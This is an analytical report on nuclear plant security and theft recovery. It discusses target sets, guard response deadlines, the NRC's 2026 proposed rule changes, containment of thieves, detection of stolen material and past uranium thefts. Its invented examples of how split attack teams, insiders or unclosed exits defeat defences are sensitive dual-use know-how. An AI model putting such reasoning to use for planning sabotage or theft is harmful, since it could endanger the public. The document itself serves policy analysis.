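A power plant has backups for its important equipment, so wrecking one pump shouldn't cause a disaster. Analysts look for target sets, which are combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss together would cause serious damage. In an invented plant, pumps A and B can each cool the fuel alone, and both draw water from the same tank. If they fail, operators can connect a spare pump that has its own water supply. This plant has two target sets:

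- pump A, pump B and the spare pump
- the tank and the spare pump

The guards succeed if at least one item in each set survives. Saving the spare pump is enough, because it belongs to both sets. If the guards lose it, they have to save both the tank and one of the two main pumps, because a main pump is useless without the tank. A company can use this kind of analysis to decide where a small number of guards would do the most good.

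The spare pump is the least certain item on the list, even though it looks like the best thing to defend, because it works only if operators can reach it and connect it. The NRC lets companies count on some operator actions. Its 2026 proposal to revise the rule would require that the operators have enough time, tolerable conditions, equipment set aside for the job, approved procedures and regular training. The attackers must also be unable to interfere. If they control the yard where the operators would have to work, the company can't count on the spare pump.

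Companies must also consider cyberattacks when they identify target sets. If someone disabled pump B over a network before the attack, the intruders would have one fewer item to destroy. Companies must also track changes at the plant, since moving or replacing equipment can create a new target set. Outsiders can't check how well companies do this. The NRC's detailed guide is not public, and its list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, marks it for official use only.

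### A deadline set by the last item

In DOE's terms, this is denial of task. Attackers who wreck pump A have reached important equipment, but the guards haven't failed as long as the tank and pump B still work. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, described the same standard in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). In the NRC's mock attacks of the 1990s, he wrote, guards had to stop the attackers from simulating the destruction of enough safety equipment to disrupt cooling.

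The NRC also wants plants to keep attackers out. Companies must normally keep vital equipment behind at least two physical barriers, and they must lock unoccupied vital areas and fit them with alarms. These measures give guards more time, but a breach doesn't by itself mean the plan has failed.

The guards' deadline depends on the quickest target set and on how the attackers divide the work. Suppose the attackers could disable the tank nine minutes after the first alarm. If the whole group then moved on to the spare pump, it might finish at minute seventeen. But if the group split up at the start and a second team disabled the spare pump at minute ten, the plant would lose its cooling then. Guards who need twelve minutes would arrive in time for the first attack but too late for the second. An analyst who assumes that the attackers move as a single group, as EASI does, would set this plant's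 deadline seven minutes too late.

Trapping the saboteurs after minute ten wouldn't restore the cooling. It would still help, because saboteurs left alone could damage more equipment, and operators can't make repairs in a building that armed attackers hold. But at that point the guards can only give the operators a chance to limit the damage, and how good that chance is depends on how quickly the fuel is heating up.

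The NRC asks for much less where there is no such deadline. Companies store older spent fuel in dry casks, robust containers that shield it. The NRC reasons that a storage site without a fuelled reactor has no reactor target sets, and that sabotage there would have much smaller consequences. In its 2026 text, companies that store fuel under the general licence that comes with a reactor don't have to interdict or neutralize attackers at the storage site.

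### The minimum of ten

Under the current rule, each company works out how many armed responders its plan needs, with a minimum of ten, and records the number in its security plans. The responders must be inside the protected area at all times and can't have other duties that might interfere with their response. Additional armed officers may support them.

Ten responders is the minimum, and a company whose analysis shows that it needs fourteen must have fourteen. The minimum therefore matters only when a company concludes that fewer than ten would be enough, and it protects the public if that conclusion is wrong. This protection is expensive, because at the earlier figure of 4.9 employees for each round-the-clock post, ten responders require about 49 people on the payroll.

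The company's own guards are supposed to stop an attack, and outside police have a secondary role. The NRC describes local, state and federal agencies as providing help "as necessary". Companies must notify the police of an attack and, where practicable, keep agreements with them that include estimated response times.

### A radiation dose as the objective

On 26 June 2026 the NRC published a proposal to rewrite section 73.55 and many of its other security rules. It was acting on Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. In the proposal, the NRC (2026) kept the duty to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize, but changed the objective to preventing any release of radioactive material that would exceed dose limits already in its licensing rules. The agency reasons that some new reactor designs don't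 have a conventional core, so "core damage" may not mean much for them.

Guards can meet one objective and fail the other in the same attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 100 units of radiation for a person at the site boundary. Attackers melt part of the core, but the building around the reactor holds in most of the radioactivity, and people at the boundary receive 5 units. The guards have failed to meet the current objective but have met the proposed one.

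This was UCS's first objection. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman said it was irresponsible to accept attacks that caused disasters worse than the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. He later added that the NRC would not count a deliberate meltdown of that severity as radiological sabotage, because the projected doses to the public would be within its limits.

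The objection is a fair reading of the text, since a meltdown inside an intact building could meet a limit on doses outside it. It also resembles GAO's doubt in 2004 about DOE's use of acute doses to decide which sites needed protection from sabotage. However, the proposed definition of a target set includes structures, so analysts would also have to consider whether attackers could breach the building.

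The NRC responds that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, and that none would have to change its programme. But they would be free to change it, and the concern is about the changes they might make. The agency had apparently not settled the matter. It asked the public how the new objective would affect security at existing plants, and whether it would benefit new plants, given that a separate section of the rules, 73.100, already offers them a flexible objective.

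The proposal also replaces "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" as the standard of confidence. The commissioners decided in October 2016 that the two phrases were equivalent in practice, so the change is smaller than it sounds. They also decided that security rules should not aim for zero risk. Neither phrase specifies a probability, so a company that calculates a 0.90 chance of stopping an attack can't tell from either version of the rule whether that is good enough.

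### Achievable target sets

Under the proposal, companies would determine which target sets attackers could actually exploit. A target set is "achievable" if attackers within the design basis threat could disable it, if its loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the dose limit, and if nobody could limit the damage between the end of the attackers' interference and that release. The result would determine what the plant has to do.

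| Result of the analysis | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, without counting on any active measures | Nothing more under section 73.55, so no armed responders; other rules still apply, such as those on cybersecurity and staff screening |
| No achievable target sets, but only because of active measures such as alarms, operator actions or armed response | Follow section 73.55, with a programme that can be limited to making sure those measures work when needed |
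| One or more achievable target sets | Follow section 73.55 in full |

The case for exempting a plant in the top row is strong, because if the strongest attack that the NRC plans for couldn't cause a serious release even with nobody defending the plant, guards would mainly be protecting the company's property. But the exemption is justified only if the analysis and the threat description behind it are right. DOE revised its threat policy repeatedly within a few years, and a plant built without guard posts would be hard to adapt if the NRC later decided that attackers had become more capable.

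The condition about limiting the damage also moves the deadline. Suppose attackers disable all the cooling at minute ten, the fuel starts to melt after two hours, and the release would pass the dose limit after six. Police retake the plant after three hours, and operators need another two to bring the release under control. By the current standard, the plant's protection fails when the fuel starts to melt. By the proposed test, the target set isn't achievable, because the operators can finish at hour five, before the release passes the dose limit. Recapture would then count as preventing sabotage, whereas today it only helps to limit the consequences.

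Somebody still has to defeat the attackers before the operators can start work, and the proposal is unclear about whether companies can count on their guards to do it. When companies identify target sets, they may count the delay that their guards cause but may not assume that the guards will win. Yet the proposal lists armed response among the active measures that can put a plant in the middle row. Perhaps the NRC means that armed response counts only for the delay it causes. If so, the final text needs to say that, because a company that assumes its guards will win could conclude that it has no achievable target sets to defend.

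### Relying on police from outside

The proposal would drop the minimum of ten responders and let each company set the number, as long as it could show that its force could defeat the design basis threat. A plant could also rely partly or entirely on police or other off-site armed responders. A plant that relied on them entirely would first need the Commission's approval. Under the draft, a plant that kept even a small armed team of its own would apparently not need that approval, though it would have to describe the off-site responders' role in its contingency plan and keep a technical justification.

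The company would have to provide "adequate delay", meaning enough time for the outsiders to arrive and defeat the attackers. The EASI formula roughly estimates how much delay is needed. The table assumes that an alarm is certain to sound when the attack starts, and that the attackers' time and the responders' time each have a standard deviation of 30% of the mean.

| Average response time | Average delay needed for a 0.90 chance of arriving in time | Average delay needed for a 0.99 chance |
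|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (guards on site) | 5.4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 30 minutes (police) | 54 minutes | 109 minutes |

The delay has to grow in proportion to the response time. If there were four equal barriers whose delays varied independently, the 109 minutes would fall to about 60, but attackers who were equally skilled at every barrier would raise it again.

Once they arrive, police also have to defeat attackers who may have had an hour to prepare. If police have a 0.99 chance of arriving in time but only a 0.60 chance of winning, their chance of stopping the attack is about 0.59. If a storm or another emergency keeps them away one time in twenty, no amount of concrete can raise the chance of stopping the attack above 0.95.

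Lyman of UCS argued that competing priorities could delay local police, and that they lack the resources and training to fight modern terrorists. The NRC's text addresses some of these concerns. Companies would have to plan for times when outside responders were unavailable, and provide layers of response so that a single failure could not leave the plant unable to defeat the attackers. It is hard to see how a plant that depended on one sheriff's office could meet the second requirement. Companies would also have to offer the police periodic training and include them in performance tests, but the NRC's qualification standards for guards would not apply to the police. Agreements with the police would still be required only "to the extent practicable".

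The off-site option can fit the timeline only at a plant where attackers would need a very long time to cause a serious release. The NRC expects its alternatives to suit mostly reactors that have built-in security features and are not cooled by ordinary water. The owner of an existing plant would have to add barriers that delay attackers by perhaps an hour on every route to every target set, and the staff would have to work around those barriers every day. UCS is right that the proposal would permit owners to replace their guards with police, but most owners of existing plants could not do so if they estimated the timeline honestly.

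Much then depends on whoever checks the timeline. The NRC says it will review new plants' measures when it approves their security plans, and use inspections to verify changes at existing plants. Lyman wrote that the agency had cut the resources for some routine security inspections by more than half. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test these plans, and will observe while the companies lead them. A fixed minimum of ten guards is a crude rule, but an inspector can check it by counting.

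### What the changes would save

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. That is about $45 million to $52 million a year, almost all of which would go to the industry. Lyman said the clear objective was to let reactor owners spend less on security. The NRC (2026) gave other reasons in a press release, where its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would focus on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security".

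The estimated saving is small enough to suggest that the NRC doesn't expect guards to disappear from existing plants. If each employee cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the 49 people needed for ten responders would cost a plant about $7.4 million. The entire annual saving would then cover ten responders at only six or seven plants, and part of that saving comes from changes to drug testing, spent fuel storage and paperwork. However, companies may use the new freedom more than the NRC expects. UCS did welcome one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against the theft of certain reactor fuels.

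### Where the proposal stands

The NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule by mid-November 2026. Public comments closed on 27 July, and Lyman still described the rule as a proposal on 10 September. In October the NRC completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) described it as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had finalized under the executive order.

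The NRC plans to put the final rule into effect 30 days after publishing it and to give companies 180 days from publication to comply. Even if it published the rule in the second half of November, the current objective and the minimum of ten armed responders would still be in force on 5 December 2026.

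## When is it acceptable to trap attackers inside instead of keeping them out?

Thieves have to get out with what they steal, so guards can sometimes rely on stopping them on the way out. Containment is a reasonable main plan if attackers can't do serious harm until they have taken the material away, and if guards can close the exits before thieves could carry out a dangerous amount. It also helps if the material is bulky, or needs so much further processing that thieves could do no damage with it in a few hours.

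Suppose intruders set off an alarm at minute 0 and reach a store of reactor fuel at minute 5. Each piece of fuel contains 0.5 kg of uranium-235, the intruders can load one piece a minute, and the gate is three minutes away. To steal 10 kg, they would have to keep loading until minute 25. If guards close the gate at minute 10, the intruders must leave the store by minute 7 to get out, and they can take only 1 kg.

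Now suppose the store holds 2 kg of plutonium metal, enough for Category I, and one person can pick it up in a minute. The thieves would be through the gate at minute 9. Faster guards could trap them, but the thieves would then be inside with material they might be able to use on the spot.

In its 1997 draft, DOE told sites to consider similar features of their material, including how portable and radioactive it was and how easily thieves could hide it. The material's category gives only a rough idea of these features.

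### Category II material that adds up to Category I

The same draft assigned containment to material in Category II or above that could roll up to Category I, meaning thieves could combine several holdings into a Category I quantity. The likely reason is that no single room holds enough, so thieves would have to visit several, which gives the guards time.

In the earlier example of three rooms with 0.8 kg of plutonium metal each, thieves need all three lots to reach Category I. The guards can accept losing control of one room, or even two, as long as they keep the thieves from taking the third lot.

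The guards therefore have to contain the thieves in an area small enough that they can't reach all three lots. If the guards hold only the outer fence, the thieves can collect all three and would then have a Category I quantity, so the case for denial would apply. DOE's 2012 definition of containment allows a tighter line around a single space or structure.

DOE was stricter about this material in other ways. The draft required staff with access to it to hold a Q clearance, as for Category I, while an L clearance was normally enough for other Category II material. DOE's 2016 order, since replaced, required sites to protect material at the higher level if roll-up could occur within a single security area. A site with all three rooms in one area would have had to give them Category I protection, and containment might no longer have been enough.

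### Research-reactor fuel

Fresh research-reactor fuel suits containment better. The National Nuclear Security Administration's training example is 10 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 19.75%. That is right at the international Category II threshold for uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, and no amount of uranium in that range counts as Category I.

Thieves would have to carry about 51 kg of uranium plus the fuel's metal casing. A practical weapon would also require further enrichment, which they couldn't do inside the fuel store. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so scattering it would do much less harm than damaging the reactor.

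According to the training slides, planners normally assume that attackers will certainly set off an alarm when they cross the Protected Area's boundary on the way in. Thieves have to cross it again with the fuel to succeed, so the guards have the time between the two crossings to respond. The plan is much weaker if the first crossing goes unnoticed.

### The NRC's proposal for Category II sites

The NRC's rules for Category II material, in section 73.67 of its regulations, date from 1979. After September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I or Category III material. The only Category II licence holders at the time were research and other non-power reactors, which the NRC handled through individual letters. It never developed extra measures specifically for Category II, so security requirements for that category fell behind those for Category III, the category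 below it.

This gap matters more now because of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. Most of today's power reactors use fuel enriched to no more than 5%, but UCS says many of the experimental small reactors now seeking licences need HALEU. Category II material may therefore soon be at sites that have never held any.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed requiring "prompt" rather than "early" detection of intruders and of the removal of material. It does not set a number of minutes for "prompt". Companies would also have to delay outsiders attempting a "bulk theft" long enough for responders to impede them and help recover the material. The proposal would also loosen the rules on sabotage at power plants.

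The invented fuel theft shows why both changes could help. If the first alarm came ten minutes late, the gates would close at minute 20, and the thieves could escape with 6 kg of uranium-235 instead of 1 kg. If the alarm came on time and a stronger door delayed the thieves by another five minutes, they would reach the fuel just as the gates closed.

The proposal is still much less demanding than the rule for power plants, where guards must be able to defeat the attackers. It sets no minimum number of armed guards for Category II sites, and a company would notify local police to recover the material. The wording is also inconsistent. One paragraph requires enough delay for responders to impede the thieves *and* help recover the material, while the paragraph on barriers uses "or". With "or", a company might argue that its barriers need only give the police time to start a chase. The NRC should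 correct this before issuing the final rule.

UCS, which opposes most of the proposal, called the part on HALEU a "bright spot". It said the fuel could be useful to terrorists trying to build nuclear weapons, and that the NRC was recognizing it as more dangerous than previously assumed. The NRC describes the same change as a shift to flexible rules that would help companies deploy new reactors. Both can be right, because companies could choose from more methods but would have to meet a stricter objective. Existing Category II sites would not need to change anything, because the NRC thinks their approved plans already meet the new objectives.

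UCS's short statement doesn't give the technical case for its view of HALEU. If thieves could make a weapon from the fuel without enriching it further, one of the main reasons for relying on containment would disappear. Containment might still be reasonable, because the fuel is bulky and thieves would probably need to take it elsewhere to use it. But the protection would depend much more on the quantity at the site, which the category barely reflects. A plant with several tonnes of HALEU would be in the same category as a research reactor with the 10 kg in the training example.

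Section 73.67 would not cover fuel inside a power plant's protected area if the plant already protected that fuel under the sabotage rules. Operators of some new reactors might be exempt from the sabotage rules if they showed that attackers couldn't cause a serious release. They would apparently have to protect their fresh HALEU under section 73.67 instead, so a plant with no armed guards against sabotage would still need a plan for theft.

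### Closing the exits

Once the alarm sounds, guards at a containment site try to cover every exit. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's slides, they may also stop the thieves from using vehicles, which makes it much harder to move more than 50 kg of fuel.

The guards also need legal authority to stop a breakout. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows DOE's guards to use deadly force only when it reasonably appears necessary and only in listed circumstances, such as self-defence. The list, which FindLaw reproduces, includes preventing the theft or "unauthorized control" of special nuclear material where there is reason to believe that a Category II quantity or more is present. The guards could therefore shoot to keep thieves from leaving with Category II material even if the thieves threatened nobody, but at a Category III store they would need some other justification.

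Private guards at commercial sites are in a different legal position. The NRC's *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards to Prevent Theft* (1988) announced a "strengthened position" on the subject, but the agency addressed it to companies with formula quantities of nuclear material, roughly Category I. A company that plans to contain thieves at a Category II site needs to determine what its guards may legally do to stop them at the gate.

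With the exits closed, the guards hold positions around the building and try to work out what is inside. One of the thieves may have left with some of the material before the last gate closed. Until somebody can count the remaining material, the commander has to keep the building surrounded and send people to search outside it.

Responders from other agencies will need to know the building. In its 2000 manual, the Department of Energy required sites with Category I or II material to keep "target folders" for these responders. The folders contained building descriptions, the locations of entrances and exits, observation positions, and the types and quantities of material.

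### Going back in

Unless the attackers surrender, somebody eventually has to enter the building and retake the material. The 2000 manual required special response teams only at sites with Category I material. Any other site could have a team only if an assessment showed that it needed one and its DOE site manager approved. A Category II site could therefore have enough guards to close the exits but nobody trained to retake the material.

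According to the training slides, the job falls to an outside tactical team, and national forces are likely to take a significant time to arrive. Once outside forces arrive, the site has to brief them and hand over command. Planners have to settle these arrangements in advance, because a mistake about who is in charge could leave an exit unguarded.

If nobody can use the material where it is, the guards can wait. A small force that could hold the exits but would lose an assault should normally keep holding them until help arrives. The commander has less freedom to wait if the attackers start damaging the building or find a way to break up the material and hide it.

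### When the attackers have hostages

Hostages make an assault more dangerous and a long wait harder to justify. Attackers might offer to release a worker in exchange for safe passage with the fuel, but guards at a containment site could hardly accept.

Refusing to open the gate to save a hostage would be harsh, but containment depends on it. If thieves knew that guards would open it, they could escape by seizing any employee. The stolen material could also endanger far more people than the thieves were holding.

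The US Department of Defense directive *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (1988) described both the protection of the weapons and the safety of the public and staff as "of paramount importance", which gives a commander little help when the two conflict.

At a site where the material is harmless until it leaves, the commander can keep the exits closed and let negotiators work for hours before ordering any assault, without giving up control of the material. The 2000 manual provided for crisis negotiators and advised sites to include them in special response team exercises every six months. The officers trained to recapture material were also trained to rescue hostages.

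### How containment fails

Containment depends on guards knowing that a theft is under way. An employee who takes material without setting off an alarm may be home before anyone knows to close the gates. The quantity gives some protection, because stealing 10 kg at 100 g a time would take 100 trips. If each exit search had an independent 5% chance of finding the material, the employee would have only about a 0.6% chance of completing all 100 trips undetected. But the searches may not be independent, because a weakness that lets the first 100 g through could let the rest through too.

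The NRC's proposed objectives for detection and delay refer to an "external adversary". For insiders, the proposal relies mainly on background investigations covering criminal records, identity, employment, education and character. These should reduce the number of employees who are likely to steal, but they can't stop a theft in progress. The NRC's separate accounting rules should eventually reveal the loss, although the material may be far away by then.

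A single open exit can also defeat containment. Suppose a site has four exits and guards have an independent 0.95 chance of closing each in time. The chance that they close all four is 0.81, and with ten exits it falls to 0.60. Thieves who choose an exit at random still have a 0.95 chance of finding it closed, but thieves who can see an open exit will use it. A site that relies on containment therefore benefits from having few exits, even if its guards are good.

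Safety rules limit a site's ability to trap attackers by closing doors, because staff must be able to get out in an emergency. The 2000 manual required evacuation plans to protect the site's security interests as well as its people. In practice, the site needs somewhere safe to gather and check everyone who leaves, or attackers could escape during the evacuation.

Thieves who can't escape with the material may also change their aim, since they may still be able to damage something or threaten to. At a research reactor, the fuel store may be in the same building as the reactor, so guards who surround the whole building could trap the thieves with a sabotage target.

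The guards then need to contain the thieves in the fuel store while denying them access to the reactor. This takes more people than covering only the exits, and it works only if there is a defensible barrier between the two areas. Without one, the site should plan to keep attackers out of the whole building, even though the fuel by itself wouldn't require it.

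## What happens once stolen nuclear material has left the site?

When thieves get away with nuclear material, the guards' task changes from protecting the material to finding it, and it could be almost anywhere. Discovering the loss is the most important step in recovery, because nobody will search until they know the material is missing. Guards may then chase the thieves before police and federal agencies take over, search for the material, check what they have found and return it to a secure site.

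### Discovering the loss

In an armed theft, guards know within minutes that something is wrong, though they may not know what the thieves took. If the material is kept in numbered, sealed containers, they can find out quickly, because a missing container or a broken seal is obvious without weighing anything. The 1997 DOE draft called for such seals alongside intrusion sensors, surveillance of the material and specialized measurements.

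A quiet theft by an employee may show up only in the site's accounts. A passage quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* describes attempts of this kind as most likely small, and the work of one or a few people. At each stock-take, staff calculate the inventory difference:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

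A positive difference would mean that material was missing if the measurements were perfect. But in a plant that handles powders and liquids, every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment, so the difference is hardly ever zero.

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 100 kg, ships 98 kg and then counts 500.8 kg. The difference is 1.2 kg. If measurement errors give that difference a standard deviation of 1 kg, it is weak evidence that any material is missing. If the plant investigates any difference above 2 kg, it would investigate about 2% of stock-takes when nothing was missing. It would catch a theft of 4 kg about 98% of the time, but a theft of 1.5 kg only 31% of the time. If better instruments halved the errors and the plant halved its threshold, it would catch the 1.5 kg theft 84% of the time, with no more false alarms.

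The accounts are also slow to reveal a theft. If the plant counts its stock every 60 days, the next count will come an average of 30 days after a theft, and staff will then need time to rule out a clerical mistake.

A similar delay can occur when material is in transit. Under the 1997 draft, DOE moved its larger quantities in its own secure transport system. The smallest category could go by ordinary carrier, but the shipper had to be able to determine where a shipment had been lost within 24 hours of a request. The receiver had to telephone promptly if a shipment didn't arrive on time. Those rules suit material that is of little use in a weapon, but they could give a thief a day's head start.

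### The chase

Guards who see the thieves leave can follow them at once. DOE's guard-force manual of 2000 required that response plans give officers specific directions for pursuit and recovery, so they would not have to improvise. The directions have to fit the local roads and the site's vehicles.

Some of the surviving guards have to stay behind, because the site may still hold other material, wounded colleagues and attackers who didn't get out. Someone also has to count the remaining material so the pursuers know what was taken.

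The area to search grows quickly. A car averaging 60 km/h in a straight line could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, about 11,300 after an hour, and about 181,000 after four hours. The real areas are smaller because cars have to follow roads, but this growth explains why police roadblocks are useful mainly in the first minutes, and why a guard who keeps the car in sight, even without being able to stop it, is more useful than a large search party an hour later.

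### Who takes over in the United States

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads the search for stolen nuclear material. Under FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the Attorney General, acting through the FBI's director, has primary responsibility for finding and recovering a weapon of mass destruction inside the country. The same part of the plan covers nuclear material that someone possesses or transports without authorization. Officials must treat any possible terrorist incident as an actual one until the Attorney General decides otherwise.

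Other agencies lead other parts of the emergency response. DOE is in charge at its own facilities, and the NRC at the ones it licenses. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, coordinates help for the public after any deliberate nuclear incident. One theft could therefore have several lead agencies. The plan relies on national bodies to coordinate them, while the FBI runs the criminal side from a joint command post near the scene. An agency that suspects a crime should immediately call the nearest FBI field office.

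The FBI gets its nuclear expertise from DOE's Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), which grew out of a failed response to an extortionist's nuclear bomb threat against Boston in 1974. Scientists from the weapons laboratories rushed to a nearby airbase, but according to WGCU (2024), missed flights and equipment problems kept them from entering the city. The FBI left a bag of fake money at the ransom spot, nobody came, and officials decided the threat was a hoax. That November, a memo reproduced by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) gave the government's Nevada office the job of searching for lost or stolen weapons and special nuclear material. The memo became the basis for NEST, originally called the Nuclear Emergency Search Team.

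The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026) sets NEST's current rules. The order took effect in August, alongside the department's new security order. A site must notify NEST of any loss of control over radioactive material that could have effects beyond the site's boundary. NEST's director decides whether to deploy the team and commands it once it deploys. The director may depart from DOE's rules when lives or national interests require an immediate decision, but must justify doing so in writing within 24 hours.

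NEST's members are mostly scientists and technicians with regular jobs at DOE's laboratories and plants, and the order notes that they may need other agencies to provide transport and security. They can tell the FBI what is in a van, but armed officers have to stop the van. Facilities with radioactive material must invite some part of NEST to an exercise every three years, which gives both a chance to check whether their plans are compatible.

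The first specialists to arrive would normally come from the Radiological Assistance Program, which has teams in nine regions. Maurer, Buntman and Butler, in *Emergency Response Contingency Measures to Respond to Unauthorized Removal of Radiological/Nuclear Material*, put the teams' response time at four hours or less. Four hours is fast for a specialist team but far too slow to help with the chase. The teams search on foot and by vehicle, and can call in helicopters and aeroplanes with radiation detectors if the area is large.

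### What the IAEA asks of states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, publishes recommendations on physical protection, and one of their four objectives is to locate and recover missing nuclear material rapidly and comprehensively. Many countries build these recommendations into their own rules. The current edition dates from 2011, and NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, still described it as the internationally recognized benchmark.

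Under the recommendations, the government should decide in advance which organizations will search on and beyond the site, and make sure they practise with the operator. The operator should detect a loss in good time, confirm it with a rapid emergency inventory and report it. Its guards should search the site for the material and, if the law allows, may continue beyond the fence in hot pursuit. Once the material is found, the operator should secure it where it is and return it to a suitable facility when the authorities agree.

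The emergency inventory is probably the most useful item on this list. It can show within hours how much material is missing, when the next routine stock-take might be weeks away. But it helps only if the operator already has a reason to suspect a loss.

Stolen material can also cross a border. The main treaty on the subject, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, requires a government to notify, as soon as possible, other countries that appear to be affected. A 2005 amendment expanded cooperation on rapid measures to find and recover stolen material, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). A government might hesitate to admit a loss to its neighbours, and neither the treaty nor the recommendations can ensure that it detects the loss.

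### Why searching is hard

Radiation spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance from a small source cuts the radiation's intensity to a quarter. A detector also has to distinguish the source from natural radiation, which comes from rock, brick and the sky and varies from street to street.

Suppose a detector registers 100 counts a second from natural radiation, and stolen material 10 metres away adds 4 counts a second. Over *t* seconds the natural count varies at random by about 10√*t*. For the extra counts to be five times that variation, searchers have to measure until 4*t* = 50√*t*, which takes 156 seconds. At 20 metres the material adds only 1 count a second, so doubling the distance makes the measurement take sixteen times as long, which is 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

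A detector in a passing car has only a few seconds to pick up the material. Even if it could do so from 10 metres away at 30 km/h, 100 cars would need about eight days to cover the 11,300 square kilometres that a thief could reach in an hour, and the thief might move the material in the meantime.

Dense material between the source and the detector absorbs some of the radiation, whether the material is deliberate shielding or just a wall or an engine. Highly enriched uranium is particularly hard to find because it emits so little. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, compared with 24,000 for plutonium-239, so its atoms decay nearly 30,000 times less often. Much of its radiation is also weak enough for the uranium itself to absorb.

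Industrial radioactive sources are much easier to detect than special nuclear material. *Advanced Radiological Search Concept of Operations* (2021), a set of training slides for search teams, gives a dose rate of more than 0.5 sieverts an hour at one metre from an unshielded radiography source, the kind used to inspect welds. At 100 metres, the dose rate would still be hundreds of times the natural level. The slides rank a lost or stolen industrial source as the most likely target of a search and special nuclear material as the least likely. Search teams will therefore get most of their real experience with objects that are easier to find than special nuclear material.

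For these reasons, detectors work best at short range, in places investigators already suspect. NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* describes NEST's mobile teams as using both threat intelligence and physical signs in their searches. An informant who narrows the search from a city to a row of garages helps more than any improvement in the detectors could.

### Identifying the material and taking it back

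Hospital patients can set off radiation detectors after some treatments, and so can ordinary goods that contain natural radioactivity, so an alarm doesn't prove that searchers have found the stolen material. To identify the source, searchers measure the energies of the radiation, which differ from one substance to another. According to Maurer and colleagues, a team can send its readings to specialists at the national laboratories, who call back within 15 minutes and give an answer within an hour. Their answer can prevent a full-scale response to a harmless object, or start one if the reading looks serious.

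The police need to preserve evidence and arrest whoever is involved, while the scientists want to make the material safe and find out whether any is still missing. If the plant lost 3 kg and searchers have found 2 kg, they still need to find the other 1 kg. Laboratory analysis can help show where the material came from.

Stolen material may be recovered in a car park or a flat, far from any vault. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, the senior DOE official who has custody of the material can declare a National Security Area on non-federal land and set up temporary versions of the protected areas of a permanent site. NEST then takes the material to the nearest designated DOE facility, which must be ready to store it at short notice. The facility may depart from its approved safety requirements in such an emergency, because leaving plutonium in a public place would usually be worse.

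### How known thefts came to light

The best-known theft of weapons-usable uranium took place in 1992 at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Over several months, an engineer named Leonid Smirnov took about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, a little at a time. The institute didn't notice because its accounts allowed for a loss of about 3% in processing, and the missing uranium fell within that allowance. In October the police arrested Smirnov at the local railway station, not knowing that he was carrying uranium, because he was with neighbours whom they suspected of stealing batteries.

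Several later cases involved similar material.

| Place and date of theft or seizure | Material | How the authorities found it | Had the owner noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murmansk, stolen November 1993 | Naval fuel with about 4.5 kg of uranium, enriched to roughly 20% | One of the thieves' circle asked a fellow officer for help selling it, about seven months later | Yes, within a day, because the thieves left a door open |
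| St Petersburg, 1994 | About 3 kg of uranium, enriched to 90% | Police arrested a man who was trying to sell it | No public sign of it |
| Munich, August 1994 | About 360 g of plutonium | German undercover operation | No country publicly reported a loss |
| Prague, December 1994 | About 2.7 kg of uranium, enriched to 88% | Police acted on a tip | No country publicly reported a loss |
| Georgia, June 2003 | About 170 g of uranium, enriched to 89% | Border guards with radiation detectors | No public sign of it |
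| Georgia, 2006 | About 80 g of uranium, enriched to 89% | Undercover operation | No public sign of it |

In most of these cases, the authorities learned of the theft by finding the material. Sellers risk being caught because they must approach strangers, some of whom are police officers or informers. A thief who already had a buyer, or who wanted to use the material, would not run that risk, so these cases probably make recovery look easier than it would be against a well-organized group.

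Murmansk is a discouraging exception. The navy knew about the theft almost at once, but the fuel stayed missing for months until someone tried to sell it. The 2003 case in Georgia shows that detectors can catch highly enriched uranium, at least where everyone has to pass close by them.

None of these quantities would have reached DOE's Category I threshold on its own. That is only mildly reassuring, because there were indications that some of the seized samples came from larger stocks (IAEA fact sheet, 2019).

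### What the IAEA's figures can and can't tell us

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Governments report to it voluntarily. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), the database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of the thefts took place during authorized transport. For thefts in the past decade, the share was nearly 70%.

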